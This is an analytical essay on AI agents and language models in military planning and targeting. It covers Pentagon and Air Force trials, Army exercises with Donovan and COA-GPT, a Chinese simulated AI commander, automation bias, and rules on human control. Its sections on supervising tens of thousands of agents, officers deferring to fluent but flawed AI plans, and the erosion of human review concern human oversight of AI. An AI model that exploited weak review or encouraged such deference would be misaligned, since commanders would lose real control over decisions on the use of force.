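In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision). The agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises that commanders will make every decision and that the agents will not select or strike targets on their own, but the agents do choose which developments to report and which responses to offer.

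Supervising the agents is also difficult. The Pentagon's general AI platform had more than 60,000 of them by May, according to Stanley. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network calls keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge. The same article cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who doubts agents because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Some tasks are therefore too complex for a model working alone to complete correctly. An agent can pass a long calculation to an ordinary program, but someone still has to check that the agent set up the right calculation.

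Thunderforge is software for planning at the operational level. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reported that Scale AI and its partners would supply it first to the US headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. The Indo-Pacific headquarters planned to use it in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The 36% saving in planning time quoted for Thunderforge is the vendor's figure. Stanley's official figures covered only targeting. Scale AI itself concedes that pilot projects in AI-enabled wargaming have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

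AI drafts some options for other headquarters. General Randall Reed, who commands the movement of American forces around the world, said in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) that AI helps his staff predict how weather and sea conditions will affect a route. He said it also helps them generate transport options that Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear arsenal, can consider in its own plans.

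### Air Force trials of machine-written plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short trials in which people and AI tools wrote courses of action for the same kinds of problem. In the second, on assigning aircraft and weapons to targets, people produced three options in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the AI tools' plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

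An official Air University account found the software about as accurate as people, which is compatible with Claude's remarks if the people made mistakes too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible correction. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and an officer checking one solution a minute would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. Once the officer has a few good options, more plans help only if a program can do most of the checking.

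The machines did much better in the third trial, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the official results:

| | Time to produce courses of action | Share judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
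| Best AI tool | Under one minute | 97% |

The table favours the AI tools because it compares the best of several with typical people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put participants under time pressure and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools did not.

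War also forces tired people to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, so a machine's advantage under those conditions is useful. A more serious limitation is that the company with the best tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance to suit its software. Battlefield reports do not arrive cleaned up, and an enemy may have planted some of them. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

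The Air Force did not name the companies. Its results support Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that machines will do well where data are plentiful and the aim is clear. They do not show that a machine would recognise a deception, because the participants were told what problem to plan against.

The US Army is testing a similar tool, COA-GPT, which uses a language model to draft courses of action. The first published tests, in 2024, used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family in a military version of StarCraft II. By July 2026 soldiers were using COA-GPT in the Army's largest experimental exercise. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) explains that officers can draw on a shared map to show the software their intent. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but still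 calls COA-GPT experimental and published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

### Exercises with Army staffs

In 2025 the US Army War College tried a general-purpose language model with higher-level planners, the staff officers of the Army headquarters for North America. They used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the system did not calculate reliably, could not really reason about geography, and lost track of information that no longer fitted in the text it could process at once. An officer planning a move needs all three abilities to work out when each unit will arrive.

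At another exercise, on 18 July 2025, a team asked Donovan for a plan early in the game. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the first plan anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose. This evidence comes from one team in one game, and a bad plan from a confident colonel might have had the same effect.

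OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has replaced it several times since. Current models can run a program to do arithmetic, consult mapping software and take in much longer documents, which has probably reduced all three technical weaknesses. But a headquarters may not get these models promptly. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, blame procurement for slowing Donovan's improvement. People would also still defer to better models, and might do so more.

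A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI more cautiously during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, according to an article three captains on its staff wrote for the Modern War Institute. The lead planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a program transcribed him. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's required format. The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, which let them send a first warning to their battalions within an hour. The executive officer used it to generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

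The planner, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action themselves at the map. They did not let AI set the commander's intent, authorise fire or accept risk. The staff wrote three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The captains consider this much faster than most brigades in such exercises, but no second staff planned the same operations without AI for comparison. They argue that the commander could spend the time saved on understanding the problem and deciding.

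The AI's fluent drafts also contained dangerous mistakes. The AI named the wrong units, reversed lines on the map, invented control measures, and miscalculated some movement times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated every draft as unverified. The network was unclassified and nobody was jamming it, so the staff had better conditions for checking than they would in war.

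Novice planners at the Army's staff college used AI in a wargame in November 2025. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), they produced more work and applied doctrine in greater depth. AI may therefore help beginners learn, provided they later practise without it.

### China's simulated commander

The fullest known attempt to replace a human commander with AI took place in a laboratory. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Chinese military's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" and given it supreme command in computer wargames. The program stood in for senior officers, who had too little time for the many games the researchers wanted to run. According to the newspaper, the program was confined to simulations because the Communist Party does not allow a machine to command its forces.

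The researchers wanted the program to behave like a human commander, so they gave it an adjustable temperament and limited its memory so that it forgot some of what it had learned. A convincing imitation would be useful for training staffs and testing plans, but it would not show that a machine commands as well as a person, because the wins and losses depend on the simulation's assumptions. The report is over two years old, and the Chinese armed forces may have secret systems that go further.

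### Losing judgement without giving it up

A government could formally reserve every decision for humans and still let machines make more of them in practice. In 2023 the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke distinguished centaurs, teams in which humans direct machines, from minotaurs, teams in which machines direct humans. They expected many future military teams to be minotaurs. "Minotaur drift" is a gradual shift to that arrangement through small conveniences that nobody thinks of as a transfer of command. Automation bias, reliance on shared models and loss of practice could each contribute.

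Researchers have measured automation bias outside headquarters. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. In a later survey experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to defer to it, while those who knew more were less inclined. Neither study tested generals, but the remark in the War College game suggests that officers can have the same bias.

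Automation bias can cancel out improvements in the machine. If the machine's recommendation is wrong with probability *e* and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors, the probability that an error gets through is

$$e(1-c)$$

If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors, 1% of recommendations are still wrong after review. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, but the reviewer sees so few errors that he stops looking hard and catches only 40% of them, 1.2% are wrong after review. These numbers are invented, but a staff could estimate its own by planting known errors in the machine's drafts and counting how many its officers find.

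Staffs that rely on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This weakens Hill and Blair's proposal to trust plans that several systems agree on. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear an "algorithmic monoculture" across whole armed forces, but that goes beyond this evidence because it also assumes that officers will stop contributing their own ideas.

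American forces came close to such a monoculture in one respect. Anthropic's Claude was the only language model in Maven, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", as CSIS reports. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, and NATO's Maven can run models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. The department is also offering its staff ChatGPT and Grok on a secure platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*). More suppliers will help, but if every model uses the same Maven map, a false report on that map can still cause errors in all their outputs.

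Medicine offers a good parallel for loss of practice. After doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The 2025 study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced specialists who had been exposed to AI for only a few months.

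We don't yet know whether the same happens to commanders. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat think it will, because command intuition needs practice. Guthrie, writing for the Australian Army's professional website The Cove, wants armies to train and defend officers' reasoning as a form of force protection. The loss of staff work is more worrying because generals learn from it and already get little practice at commanding wars. An army could test for the effect by regularly having staffs plan without AI and comparing their plans with those from earlier years.

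### The cost of refusing AI

Refusing AI to protect human judgement also has drawbacks, because military planning can be slow. An operational plan can take two years to write and is often obsolete by the time it is printed, according to a report quoted in The Washington Times (2026). Air forces that use the standard American method plan each day's sorties over a 72-hour cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI could shorten that cycle and speed up the supply of ammunition to artillery units while people keep control. Its forecasts are based on case studies rather than measured results.

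Slow planning can get people killed at the front. The US Army's rule is that a headquarters should use only a third of the time available and leave the rest to its subordinate units. If a brigade has 72 hours and spends 48 on its own order, its battalions get 24 hours to scout the ground, rehearse and move, half of the 48 they should have. Planners working without AI also make mistakes, and more than half of their plans in the Las Vegas trial failed the test. Nobody has published a figure for the lives that faster staff work would save, and it would depend on how many bad plans got through when staffs used AI.

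In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study supported by the Pentagon's AI office, Benjamin Jensen argues for smaller staffs that use AI agents, with people who can verify the results and take over if the network fails. Both requirements limit how far staffs can shrink. A staff cut to the size that works with AI may be too small to plan without it, so an army that wants the backup has to keep paying for officers who seem unnecessary on most days.

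Officers in the brigade at Fort Polk used AI for the clerical work, where most of the delay was, and devised the plan themselves. In doing so, they gave up the chance that a machine would think of a better plan. A staff could recover some of that chance by writing down its own ideas before asking for the machine's, which would also reduce anchoring on the machine's suggestions.

### Rules on human control

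The rules are clearest for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was a political commitment without inspections. The next month, Congress passed a defence act that made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, repeated the American promise to DefenseScoop in June 2026.

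Correll also said that AI was speeding up his command's decisions and "enabling all kinds of insights". Despite the promise of human control, a president could still rely on a summary or warning that a machine produced. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the computer's report. Someone in his position today might see several systems repeat the same false alarm because they all draw on one faulty sensor, so a useful safeguard would also require evidence from an independent source.

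For conventional war, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it applies to weapons, not to software that drafts campaign plans. No treaty specifically limits how far generals may rely on a machine's advice, though they remain responsible under the laws of war for their orders.

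Companies have tried to set limits by contract. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and domestic mass surveillance. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Its terms would not have stopped a commander from approving every plan Claude proposed, even if Anthropic had kept them.
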